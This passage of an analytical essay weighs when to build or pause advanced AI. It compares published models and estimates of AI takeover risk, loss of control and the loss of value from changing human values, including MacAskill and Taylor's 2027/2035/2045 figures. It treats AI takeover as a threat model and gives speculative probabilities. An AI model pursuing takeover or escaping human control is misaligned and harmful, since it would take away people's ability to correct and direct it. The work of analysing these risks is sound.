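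Kokotajlo expects much more from a delay. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not if companies continue to race, and cites roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe under Plan A. If the risk without the plan is 50 percent, the plan removes 35 percentage points, and the break-even shift is 41 percent over the ten years. But Plan A would also require developers to publish their safety methods, let the United States and China inspect each other's data centres, and spread AI among many companies and countries. A slowdown without these measures would reduce the risk by less than 35 points.

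The same problem affects the estimates of takeover risk in Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). They range from 7 percent, where strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work, to 75 percent, where developers make almost no effort on safety. The 68-point gap therefore measures the difference between taking the danger seriously and not doing so, and a ten-year delay might reduce the risk very little if people remained careless.

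Each year of a delay also wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk by the same amount. One commenter on an earlier proposal guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of human-level AI would provide about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. If ten years lowered the risk from 20 to 10 percent, and the first year accounted for five of those points, the other nine would lower it by only about 0.6 points each. At a combined loss of 1 percent a year, the best choice would then be to pause for one year and go ahead.

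### Pausing now or at human level

Two pauses of equal length might lead to about the same amount of value change but improve safety by very different amounts, depending on when they happen. Many people who favour a pause therefore want to wait until AI can do much of the safety research. Greenblatt would ideally pause around when AI can automate all safety-relevant work. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade, but a billion aligned AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast might do it in a few years. For this reason, Plan A lets AI advance to the level of top human experts and pauses there in the mid-2030s.

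Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes a similar argument about work on values. A commenter had suggested using a pause to study how to make AI better at philosophy and persuade companies to build systems that care about doing good. Davidson replied that a pause would plausibly be ten times as useful for this if AI was already capable enough to help, and that he would choose an international pause in two years over an immediate one. He thinks a pause shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing useful. If he is right, waiting for better AI before pausing could reduce λ as well as the risk of takeover.

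The commenter wasn't convinced that AI would help. Training works best where there is plenty of data and quick feedback, and philosophy offers little of either. AI might become much better at making persuasive arguments than correct ones, which could make people's thinking about values worse. On this view, an early pause is needed to fix the problem before anyone relies on AI advice.

Suppose value change during a two-year pause reduces the future's value by 1 percent, whenever the pause happens, and the risk of catastrophe without a pause is 20 percent. An early pause lowers the risk by one percentage point, and a later one lowers it by ten. The early pause raises the expected value of the future only from 0.800 to 0.802, because value change cancels most of the small gain in safety. The later pause raises it to 0.891. The early pause would have to be almost fifty times as likely to happen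 as the later one to be the better choice, compared with just over ten times if there were no value change.

Critics doubt that the later pause would happen. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that once AI can do most human work, companies will have enormous profits to protect and will lobby hard against stopping. AI that speeds up safety research will also speed up research on capabilities, probably by more, since progress there is easier to measure. If someone in a garage can do work that once required a team of scientists, inspectors will find it harder to catch rule-breakers. Dickens admits that mass unemployment might make the public so hostile to AI that a pause becomes easier.

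Katja Grace argues in *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026) that nobody can stop AI development at a moment's notice. Negotiations take time, and systems keep improving in the meantime. Developers may also not recognise the right moment to stop until it has passed.

A later pause might also lose more of the future's value through value change than an early one of the same length. In Plan A, only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Kokotajlo expects political factions to collapse and re-form around new issues, and new ideologies, partly invented by AI, to replace old ones. Two years of that could change prevailing values more than twenty ordinary years. If the later pause in the example lost 10 percent of the future's value instead of 1 percent, it would raise the total only to 0.810. It would then be better than the early pause only if it was at least a fifth as likely to happen.

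Outside risk could rise too. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* suggests that fairly advanced AI may make engineered pandemics more likely before superintelligence can help defend against them, and that great powers may be especially likely to fight in the years before superintelligence. Pausing at human-level AI would prolong this dangerous period, while pausing earlier would postpone it.

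Several things limit how long a pause can remain useful, whenever it begins. Astral Codex Ten lists the collapse of the treaty, secret projects using the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors might miss, and hardware so cheap that anyone could train a dangerous system. A collapse could push p above its original level, because the renewed race would start with all the computing power built up during the pause. To try to prevent this, Plan A would have the two countries destroy the data centres built since the agreement if it breaks down.

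The world may be able to pause more than once. Davidson treats a pause as spending limited "chips", a view that best fits a company or country with a short lead over its rivals. Grace thinks an early pause would make a later one much more likely, because governments would already have the machinery and the public would have seen that stopping is possible. One reader replied by pointing to the Covid pandemic, which may have left many people less willing to accept emergency measures. Another thought an early pause was about as likely to help the chances of a later one as to hurt them.

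This effect could easily matter more than the early pause's direct benefit. In the original example, where each pause loses 1 percent of the future's value, the early pause has a net gain of only 0.2 percent and the later one 9 percent. If pausing early raised the chance of the later pause from 10 to 15 percent, that would add more than 0.4 percent. If it lowered the chance to 5 percent, the early pause would do more harm than good.

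## Models of AI timing that leave value change out

Formal models of when to build advanced AI differ mainly in what they count as the downside of waiting, which may be the chance that another disaster strikes first, the deaths of people AI could have saved, or forgone economic growth. The models below all treat values as fixed, but each has a place where a loss from value change could be added, and adding one shows how far the best date would move.

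### State risk and transition risk

A state risk, such as nuclear war, lasts as long as a civilisation stays in a vulnerable condition, so the total danger grows each year. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from a change, such as the launch of the first superintelligence. Waiting adds to state risk but gives researchers time to reduce the transition risk.

The Effective Altruism Forum post behind the stopping rule gives the simplest version of this trade-off. The goal is to maximise the chance of reaching a "win-state", in which aligned superintelligence helps humanity achieve its full potential. If outside risk is a constant h per year and AI risk falls at a steady proportional rate k per year, the best time to launch is when AI risk has fallen to h / (h + k). With h at 0.1 percent and k at 10 percent, this threshold is about 1 percent.

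The author admits ignoring the possibility that some win-states are much better than others, which is the difference that value change would make. A yearly loss of v from value change raises the launch threshold to (h + v) / (h + v + k). If v is 0.5 percent, the acceptable risk rises from 1 percent to 5.7 percent, and if v is 1 percent, it rises to 9.9 percent. But if values improved by 0.1 percent a year, this would cancel the outside risk, and waiting would be worthwhile as long as AI risk kept falling, however slowly.

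*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese 2022) was an early attempt to estimate both kinds of risk, with the aim of minimising total existential risk. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by one percentage point. On Ord's estimates, the state risk from nuclear war, climate change, natural disasters and similar dangers is only about 0.003 percent a year. A year's delay would then remove about 300 times as much risk as it added, and if there were no other dangers, humanity could safely wait for centuries.

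Other new technologies make waiting less safe. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other man-made risks besides AI add up to about 8 percent this century, close to his 10 percent for AI. An aligned superintelligence might prevent these catastrophes if it arrived first. McAleese would prefer to slow down the other technologies too, which would leave more time for alignment research.

One reader doubted that lowering the risk from 50 to 49 percent would take about as long as lowering it from 2 to 1 percent. McAleese had assumed that a growing number of researchers, working on systems more and more like the final one, would make up for diminishing returns, but conceded that this assumption might underestimate how quickly returns diminish.

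How AI risk falls over time matters more if values are getting worse. Suppose each year of waiting loses 1 percent of the future's value, and there are no other risks. If AI risk falls by the same amount each year and reaches zero after 50 years, it is best to wait the full 50 years. If it instead falls each year by a fiftieth of what remains, it starts out falling just as fast, but the best delay is only about 20 years, and launching then would still carry a one-in-three chance of catastrophe.

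McAleese also suggests that delay could give genetically enhanced, more intelligent people time to take over managing AI. The same reader pointed out that enhanced people might have different values, or might subjugate everyone else. Either would count toward λ, unless the new values turned out to be better.

*Differential technological development*, a blog post from the charity evaluator GiveWell, calculates how much AI risk would have to rise to cancel the benefit of getting AI sooner. It uses a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, in which the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, including five percentage points from AI. The post spreads the other 14 points evenly over 2015 to 2100 and assumes that safe AI would end those dangers. Getting AI a year earlier would then avoid 0.16 points of other risk, so it would lower total risk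 unless it raised AI risk by more than 3.29 percent in relative terms, from 5 percent to about 5.16 percent.

The author has no estimate of how much AI risk would rise, but gives an example. If 20 more years of research would halve AI risk, each year of research removes 0.125 points. That is less than the 0.16 points of risk that each year of waiting adds, so speeding up AI would be safer. An improvement in values of 0.1 percent a year would reverse this result. With an 81 percent chance of survival, that improvement would be worth about 0.08 points a year, about twice the net 0.04 points of risk that waiting adds.

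The result also depends on AI being a smaller danger than everything else combined. Tomasik commented that he thought AI risk was close to ten times all other risks combined. At that ratio, a rise of only 0.12 percent in AI risk would cancel the benefit of getting AI a year sooner.

GiveWell mentions that the pace of progress could affect who builds AI and what attitudes they have. In its example, developers in a peaceful world are more likely to put safety first. This effect belongs in Δ rather than λ.

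### Bostrom's model for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He had planned to include an impersonal analysis, which would also count future generations, but he set it aside and says he may never write it. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because without superintelligence everyone now alive will die, most within a few decades.

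Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

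(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom has said that the calculation is not meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. It does not account for how the gains are distributed, and it gives a person's thousandth year the same weight as their next one. It also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

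Including that option lowers the acceptable risk enormously. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and k the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Expected years of life are highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

This is the forum post's threshold with ordinary deaths in place of outside risk, apart from the small correction for m₁. The table applies it to a starting risk of 50 percent. The delays without value change are Bostrom's, and the other figures follow from his formula. The last column assumes that each year of waiting also makes life after the launch 1 percent less valuable.

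| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch | Best delay with value change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | 50 percent | None |
| 10 percent | 9.4 years | 19 percent | 6.8 years |
| 50 percent | 3.9 years | 3.4 percent | 3.4 years |
| 90 percent | 1.7 years | 1.0 percent | 1.5 years |

Very slow safety progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. The longest delays occur when the risk starts out very high and falls slowly. At a starting risk of 99 percent and a fall of 0.1 percent a year, Bostrom's best delay is 58 years. (A reader who rebuilt the model found a mistake in one of his figures: for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the best delay is about 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

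In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay is only about eight months. The earlier worked example, which also counted only people now alive, gave eleven years using current mortality. The difference comes from the death rate. Bostrom assumes a constant 2.5 percent a year, which gives the right average lifespan, but only about 0.7 percent of people die each year because most deaths come in old age. With a rate of 0.7 percent, his formula gives 12 years. The true answer would be somewhat shorter, since the people now alive will get older, but Bostrom's simplification still makes haste look much better than it should.

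He also gives each year of life a quality weight, which may be higher after the launch. Value change could affect this weight, because those who control AI would have great influence over how everyone else lives. A fixed improvement in quality, even an infinite one, would shorten the eight-month delay only to about five months. But if each year of waiting made later life just over 0.2 percent worse, it would be best to launch immediately.

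Bostrom then discounts the future by 3 percent a year, which lengthens the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years because the extra centuries of life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay falls to zero. It rises again to 1.1 years if people also value each extra year less than the one before.

### Quickly to AGI, then a pause

So far, the model has assumed that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once AGI exists, because researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. In most of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, then 25 percent for a year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the next five years, and 2 percent a year after that. The risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years.

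The best pause tends to end just as progress slows. If AGI were available now and progress slowed to 5 percent after the initial burst, the best pause would last 1.3 years at a starting risk of 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years at 80 percent.

Bostrom then supposes that AGI is ten years away, that the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then, and that people can choose to get there sooner. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. It is best to launch no earlier than AGI would have arrived by default only if the risk starts at about 95 percent or more. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that people should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

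Worsening values would be a further reason to hurry and would shorten the best pause. One of Bostrom's tests gives a rough idea of how much. He doubles the death rate during the pause to represent a more dangerous world, which has nearly the same effect as losing 2.5 percent of the future's value each year. The best pause falls from 1.3 years to 6.6 months if the starting risk is 20 percent, but stays at 1.3 years if it is 50 percent. Even with a large yearly loss, a short pause is still worthwhile because safety improves so fast at first. If values were improving, the ten years that his plan skips would have a benefit that the model leaves out.

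Another version lets developers learn how dangerous their system is. They start by assigning equal probability to seven possible risk levels from 1 to 99 percent, and run a new test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth. Testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years in one scenario and shortens it from 6.3 to 4.2 years in another. In both scenarios, developers do better by following a rule that responds to evidence than by fixing a date in advance.

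Bostrom's formulas leave out the harmful side effects of pauses that he lists elsewhere in the paper. He thinks these depend on how the pause comes about. The leading developer could use up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up, but current leads last only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but it carries more risk that AI work moves to the military or that leaders use AI to seize power. A worldwide ban might avoid some of those dangers, but the system for enforcing it could become totalitarian. So λ could be close to zero for a developer's voluntary pause and substantial for a worldwide ban of the same length.

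### Objections to counting only existing people

Most published criticism of the paper concerns its moral stance. Jan Kulveit objects that existing people care about more than how long and how well they live. They may want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, or want to live in a society they understand. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours a later launch while concern for parents favours an earlier one, and that AI could help people understand the world. Kulveit's objection provides another way to include value change, because if people now alive care about what kind of society comes after them, a change in its values can be a loss to them even if it never shortens their lives.

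Habryka objects more harshly, comparing the stance to that of someone who doesn't mind killing others to live longer. He argues that earlier generations who adopted it would have risked everything for a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom answers that he does not endorse the view all things considered. He thinks it deserves some weight alongside other moral views, and that it describes how governments behave better than equal concern for all possible future people does. Governments, he argues, spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on benefits for current citizens, and often leave large debts to their successors. Habryka replies that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

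Even a little concern for future generations makes the recommended delay much longer. The reader who found the mistake in Bostrom's figures also calculated that people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations should wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 percent to 6 percent. For future generations, the longer delay would be worthwhile unless value change during the extra ten years or so reduced the future's value by more than about 13 percent.

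The same reader found one implication of the model disturbing. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom can also stand for the fraction of people the launch is expected to kill, so the simple calculation treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97 percent of people. But the survivors in the second case could rebuild, so anyone who cares about future generations should prefer it, and most people would find even that outcome horrifying. Bostrom replied that there may be moral reasons to distinguish killing people by lottery from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even if everyone faced the same odds.

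Another commenter thought Bostrom had overlooked fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to powerful people who had aligned AI to themselves. If a quarter of launches without a catastrophe led to lives as bad as the others were good, the 97 percent limit would fall only to 94 percent, because the remaining gain in lifespan is so large. If half of them did, launching would never be worthwhile. The case for delay depends on how the chance of such bad lives changes over time. If waiting raised it from 10 to 20 percent, the expected value of a launch without a catastrophe would fall by a quarter.

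Some readers wanted Bostrom to take other ways of extending life more seriously. He models a sharp fall in mortality before AI is deployed, which lengthens the best pause, but he doesn't estimate how likely this is. He agrees that better longevity medicine or progress in cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would be a reason to wait longer. But he points out that very few people choose cryonics and that longevity research has been slow.

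In the basic model, counting only the living doesn't put off the launch forever, even if each new generation repeats the calculation. The rule sets an acceptable level of risk, and safety work eventually lowers the risk to that level. But Bostrom describes a similar problem in practice. If the people in charge are usually neither very old nor very sick, they may prefer to wait for decades, and by then others in the same position will have replaced them.

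### Economic growth and cumulative risk

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) weighs the risk of extinction against economic growth. In his basic model, a planner who wants to maximise expected well-being chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone in any year. The planner should switch it off when the value of a year of life, as a multiple of the average person's yearly consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. If AI produces 10 percent growth at a risk of 1 percent a year, the planner should stop when that multiple reaches ten. In the United States today, it is about six.

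How long the planner should run the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the planner should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being has an upper limit only slightly above its present level, the best run can be as short as four and a half years, with an extinction risk of about 4 percent. Bostrom points out in his summary of earlier models that the planner can accept far more risk if AI also reduces deaths from other causes.

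Waiting has no benefit in the basic model, because the AI never gets safer. An extension adds a six-month pause that reduces the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. Depending on the assumptions, the pause raises the value of the future by as much as 3.3 percent or, because it delays growth, lowers it by around 0.4 percent. Value change at 1 percent a year would reduce the value of everything after the pause by a further 0.5 percent, which would cancel a small gain from pausing but not the largest one.

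In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) examine technology as a whole and find that faster progress can make humanity safer. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on the current level of technology. Cumulative risk is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. For example, a level with a risk of 0.1 percent a year is about half as dangerous if humanity spends 50 years there instead of 100. Stopping forever at any level with some risk makes catastrophe eventually certain.

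Wealth can strengthen this effect. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they should be willing to spend a larger share of their income on safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner. According to the abstract of a later version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

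*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) describes the effect of speeding up all technology together, whereas delaying AI would slow one technology while others continued. Its result therefore does not show that building AI sooner is safer. The result can also fail if safety policy improves at its own pace, because faster technology may then outpace it. AI could outpace alignment research in this way if the research needs a certain number of years however quickly AI advances.

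The case for speed is also weaker for transition risks, which come from each new discovery. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of building an AI with unknown, immediate effects. Doubling the pace of discovery may double the yearly risk and halve the number of years, leaving the total risk unchanged. If making many discoveries at once is more dangerous than making them one by one, going faster can increase the total risk, unless it also leads people to spend enough extra on safety.

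They define an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently reduces welfare to around zero, so their measure of risk would not include a lasting 5 percent loss from worse values. The model could be extended to include such a loss in two ways. If values get worse over time, faster progress leaves less time for them to worsen before lock-in. If technology itself changes values, as Hanson's account suggests, a society's values will have changed in much the same way by the time it reaches a given level of technology, however long that takes.

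A pause on AI alone would stop some of these changes but not others. Suppose that worsening values reduce the future's value by 1 percent a year, half because of advances in AI and half because of everything else. If a ten-year pause completely stopped the half caused by AI, λ would be about 5 percent instead of nearly 10.

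## Estimates of the future's value if advanced AI comes in 2027, 2035 or 2045

In a January 2026 research note for Forethought, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor estimated how good a future without AI takeover would be if advanced AI arrived in 2027, 2035 or 2045. Their estimates are the closest anyone has come to quantifying what the timing models leave out. They wanted to work out which of these scenarios people should prepare for, so they didn't judge whether delaying AI would be worthwhile. Readers can judge that by combining their figures with an estimate of takeover risk.

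### Three dates and one scale

Each date is when AI becomes able to do all AI research and development without human help. If that happens by the end of 2027, MacAskill and Taylor expect one of today's leading American companies to reach that point first, in a world much like the present one. Few industries besides software would have adopted AI, and no binding international agreements would exist. AI would then improve very quickly. By 2035, governments and companies would have had a decade to get used to AI, and China might be ahead. By 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead, and AI would probably improve more gradually after taking over the research.

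MacAskill and Taylor treat the value of the future as the chance of avoiding AI takeover multiplied by the future's value if humanity avoids it, much like the product of Surviving and Flourishing. A footnote in *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* sets the future's value at 0 after a takeover and 1 for the best achievable future. This makes u zero by definition, so someone who shares Barnett's view of AI successors would have to adjust the results.

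They think takeover is probably less likely if AI arrives later, but they estimate only the other factor, the value of a future without takeover. They assume that nearly all the expected value comes from futures close to the best achievable one, and that certain failures over the next century would make such a future almost impossible. The value is then roughly the chance of avoiding every one of those failures.

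The last step is the chance that a civilisation reaches a near-best future once it has avoided all these failures. MacAskill and Taylor have no strong opinion about how this chance varies with the date, so they set it to 1 for every date. This makes the absolute totals too high, but it doesn't affect the ratios between dates if the true chance is the same for each.

### The estimates

Each probability in the table assumes that humanity has avoided takeover and the failures in the rows above.

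| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough starting values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or aggregation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
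| Published total | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, so either the published total of 0.14 or one of the probabilities must be wrong. The other totals match the products of their probabilities, apart from rounding.

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources, for example after a coup carried out with AI. Both authors start from the chance that a country gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. Taylor puts China's chance at 10, 30 and 50 percent for 2027, 2035 and 2045, and America's at 85, 55 and 35 percent. A Chinese advantage would lead to extreme concentration about half the time. An American advantage would lead to it 22, 10 and 7 percent of the time for the three dates. The American figure falls because later dates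 allow more preparation and a slower takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it).

For 2035, this gives a risk of (0.30 × 0.50) + (0.55 × 0.10), or about 20 percent. The American part of the risk falls from 19 points in 2027 to 5.5 in 2035 and 2.5 in 2045, while the Chinese part rises from 5 to 15 to 25 over the same years. The total is lowest in 2035 because most of the American improvement has happened by then, while much of the Chinese increase is still to come.

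MacAskill reasons the same way but gives China less chance of dominating. For advanced AI arriving in 2027, 2035 and 2045, he puts the chance that any country gains a decisive advantage at 90, 75 and 60 percent, and the chance that the United States rather than China wins the race at 95, 80 and 50 percent. China's chance of a decisive advantage is therefore 4.5, 15 and 30 percent.

The other catastrophes, mainly war and engineered pandemics, make little difference to the totals. Between 2035 and 2045, the chance of avoiding them falls by 1 percentage point in Taylor's estimates and 1.5 in MacAskill's. That is 0.1 to 0.15 points a year, close to the outside risk of 0.1 percent a year in the forum post on deployment risk. MacAskill attributes half of the expected loss from such catastrophes to extinction, and the rest to survivors having to face the same dangers again or ending up on a worse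 path.

Starting values are good enough if reflection would turn them into values that lead to a near-best future, and if enough people with power hold them. Taylor thinks they are more likely than not to be good enough whichever of the three dates advanced AI arrives, while MacAskill never puts the probability above 20 percent. He gives some weight to the possibility that only people who already have broadly utilitarian sympathies have good enough values. Both also worry about concentrations of power that fall short of extreme. If 100 people ran the world, for example, they would be less likely to include anyone with the right values than the people who hold power in a democracy.

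Reflection can fail because people lock in their values too early, suppress important, true ideas, or adopt ideas that corrupt their values in ways they would not endorse. Aggregation fails when people with good values cannot get what they want by bargaining, for instance because others make threats or ban whatever the minority values most.

Unendorsed value change is therefore only one part of this component, and neither Taylor nor MacAskill gives it a separate number. Taylor worries about it more on long timelines, when ideologies created with AI might compete for people's minds. MacAskill is especially unsure about this component. He expects the best ideas to win in an open society, but accepts Taylor's suggestion that if AI-made ideas become dangerous enough, a state that controls information might protect people from them. This possibility would favour a world led by China, which may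 explain why MacAskill's figure barely falls between 2035 and 2045.

### What the totals imply for delay

MacAskill and Taylor use the ratios between totals to compare safety work in different scenarios. On Taylor's figures, preventing one percentage point of takeover risk in 2035 does as much good as preventing 1.29 points in 2027. On MacAskill's, the equivalent is 1.54 points. The same ratios show when a later date would be better overall.

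Delaying advanced AI from 2027 to 2035 raises the value of a future without takeover by 29 percent (Taylor) or 54 percent (MacAskill). λ is therefore negative, and the risk of takeover probably falls too, so both effects favour the later date. 2035 could be the better choice even if the delay made takeover more likely. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 75 percent with AI in 2027, the chance with AI in 2035 could be as low as 58 percent on Taylor's figures, or 49 percent on MacAskill's, before the later date became worse.

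After 2035 the two effects conflict. Delaying advanced AI from 2035 to 2045 reduces the value of a future without takeover by 48 percent on Taylor's totals and 37 percent on MacAskill's. To make up for this, the chance of avoiding takeover has to rise by a factor of 1.93 on Taylor's totals and 1.58 on MacAskill's.

| Chance of avoiding takeover in 2035 | Chance needed in 2045 (Taylor) | Chance needed in 2045 (MacAskill) |
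|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 58 percent | 47 percent |
| 40 percent | 77 percent | 63 percent |
| 50 percent | 96 percent | 79 percent |
| 60 percent | Impossible | 95 percent |
| 75 percent | Impossible | Impossible |

If the chance of avoiding takeover with AI in 2035 is already above about 52 percent (Taylor) or 63 percent (MacAskill), waiting until 2045 would not be worthwhile even if AI were then perfectly safe. Using the product of Taylor's components instead of the published total lowers the required increase in that chance to a factor of 1.75 and raises Taylor's limit to 57 percent. Greenblatt's 25 percent risk of takeover implies a 75 percent chance of avoiding it, which is above all these limits. Someone who thinks AI in 2035 would almost certainly take over could still favour 2045, because raising the chance of avoiding takeover from 10 to 20 percent would be enough on either Taylor's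 or MacAskill's figures.

Spread evenly over the decade, the losses come to 6.4 percent a year for Taylor and 4.5 percent for MacAskill. Both are far higher than the yearly rates Greenblatt, Habryka and Riggs give, which range from 0.002 to 1 point. In the worked example, where the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, no delay is worthwhile if the yearly loss exceeds 2.5 percent.

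Taylor and MacAskill disagree more about the choice between 2027 and 2045. Taylor's total is a third lower for 2045, so the chance of avoiding takeover would have to rise by half to make up for it. MacAskill's total is only about 2 percent lower. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 75 percent in 2027, then 2045 is better on MacAskill's figures if the chance rises to at least 77 percent. On Taylor's published figures, 2045 can't be better, because the chance would have to rise above 100 percent.

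### How firm the numbers are

MacAskill and Taylor call the estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think many of its simplifying assumptions are too strong. Taylor describes several of the probabilities as "illegible guesses". They had expected later dates to score higher because short timelines seem so chaotic, and say they had not fully appreciated how much China's growing influence would matter. Even after the calculation, they thought a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the shortest timeline look best. They care more about the general point that the value of avoiding takeover depends on when AI arrives.

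The assumption that only near-best futures count is one of those that matter most. If every other future without takeover is instead worth a tenth as much as a near-best one, the factor by which the chance of avoiding takeover has to rise between 2035 and 2045 falls from 1.93 to 1.52 for Taylor, and from 1.58 to 1.16 for MacAskill. MacAskill's figure changes so much because he thinks near-best futures are very unlikely, so the other futures now supply most of the expected value. Taylor's totals for these two dates are three to four times as high as MacAskill's, which didn't affect the original ratios but matters once other futures have value.

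The totals also don't cover the years between the three dates. Both authors estimate a higher value for 2035 than for 2027 or 2045, but the value could peak in 2031 or 2039, so a delay that ends in 2038 might gain or lose value.

### Changed values and changed rulers

The table shows how much each component falls between 2035 and 2045, and its share of the total fall. The shares are calculated with logarithms because the components are multiplied together, and they are based on the product of Taylor's components instead of the published total.

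| Component | Taylor: fall | Taylor: share of total | MacAskill: fall | MacAskill: share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | 6% | 12% | 7% | 16% |
| Other catastrophes | 1% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Starting values | 15% | 30% | 30% | 73% |
| Reflection and aggregation | 27% | 57% | 4% | 8% |

MacAskill attributes almost nine-tenths of the fall to concentration of power and starting values. His reasons mostly concern who is in charge and how few of them there are, both of which can change without anyone changing their mind.

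Taylor attributes more than half of the fall to reflection and aggregation. This component covers possible changes in people's values that they would not endorse, but also early lock-in, suppressed ideas and failed bargains. Even if unendorsed change explained the component's entire fall, it would account for a loss of 27 percent on Taylor's figures and less than 4 percent on MacAskill's.

Shifts in power and changes of mind both count toward λ. If the loss comes mainly from a shift of power between countries, an agreement that stops either side from dominating could prevent much of it. Such an agreement would do less to prevent losses from ideologies that spread within both countries.

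*Delaying AI* names extreme concentration of power as the main reason short timelines are worse, but this explains less than a fifth of the improvement from 2027 to 2035 on either set of figures. Starting values and reflection both improve more. Milder concentrations of power may account for part of the discrepancy, because they affect starting values.

Some of the fall after 2035 may not be a loss. For example, half of all possible worlds might be careful and half careless. Careful worlds would avoid takeover whenever AI arrives, and have a value of 0.3. Careless worlds would avoid takeover only if AI arrives late, and then have a value of 0.1. With early AI, the average value of a future without takeover would be 0.3, because only careful worlds avoid takeover. With late AI, the average would fall to 0.2, because it would include the careless worlds, although no world would be worse. Expected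 value, counting takeovers as zero, would rise from 0.15 to 0.20.

Taylor allows for this effect when estimating reflection. A society that avoided both takeover and coups on a short timeline must have been unusually competent, so its reflection is likely to go better too. The break-even factors are still correct because they account for the extra worlds that survive, but λ may be smaller than the 37 to 48 percent fall suggests.

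### Why China's influence grows

MacAskill and Taylor assume that authoritarian countries would control more of the future if advanced AI came later, and they give a few reasons. China would have more time to learn to make advanced chips, and its companies would have more time to catch up. Later AI progress may also depend more on building chips in huge numbers, and China may be better at expanding industrial production quickly. They don't explain how they got from these reasons to their particular probabilities. One reader of the note asked why anyone should expect the United States to lose its lead, and complained that such an important premise went almost unexplained.

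AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives a more detailed argument for the forecast that America would stay ahead through 2027 and 2028. The forecasters estimate that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent. They expect China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if America continues to enforce its export controls poorly. Strict enforcement that also covered chipmaking equipment could delay this until the late 2030s. They agree that China would be in a strong position if the decisive period came in the 2030s, partly because it has more energy.

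This supports the direction of MacAskill and Taylor's estimates, but the timing could change their conclusion. If China becomes self-sufficient in chips by 2032, much of the shift in power will have happened before 2035, and waiting until 2045 will make less difference. If it takes until 2038, the shift will fall between 2035 and 2045, when their totals decline. So the date at which delay stops being worthwhile depends partly on how well American officials enforce export controls. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that the controls have been "incredibly successful" so far.

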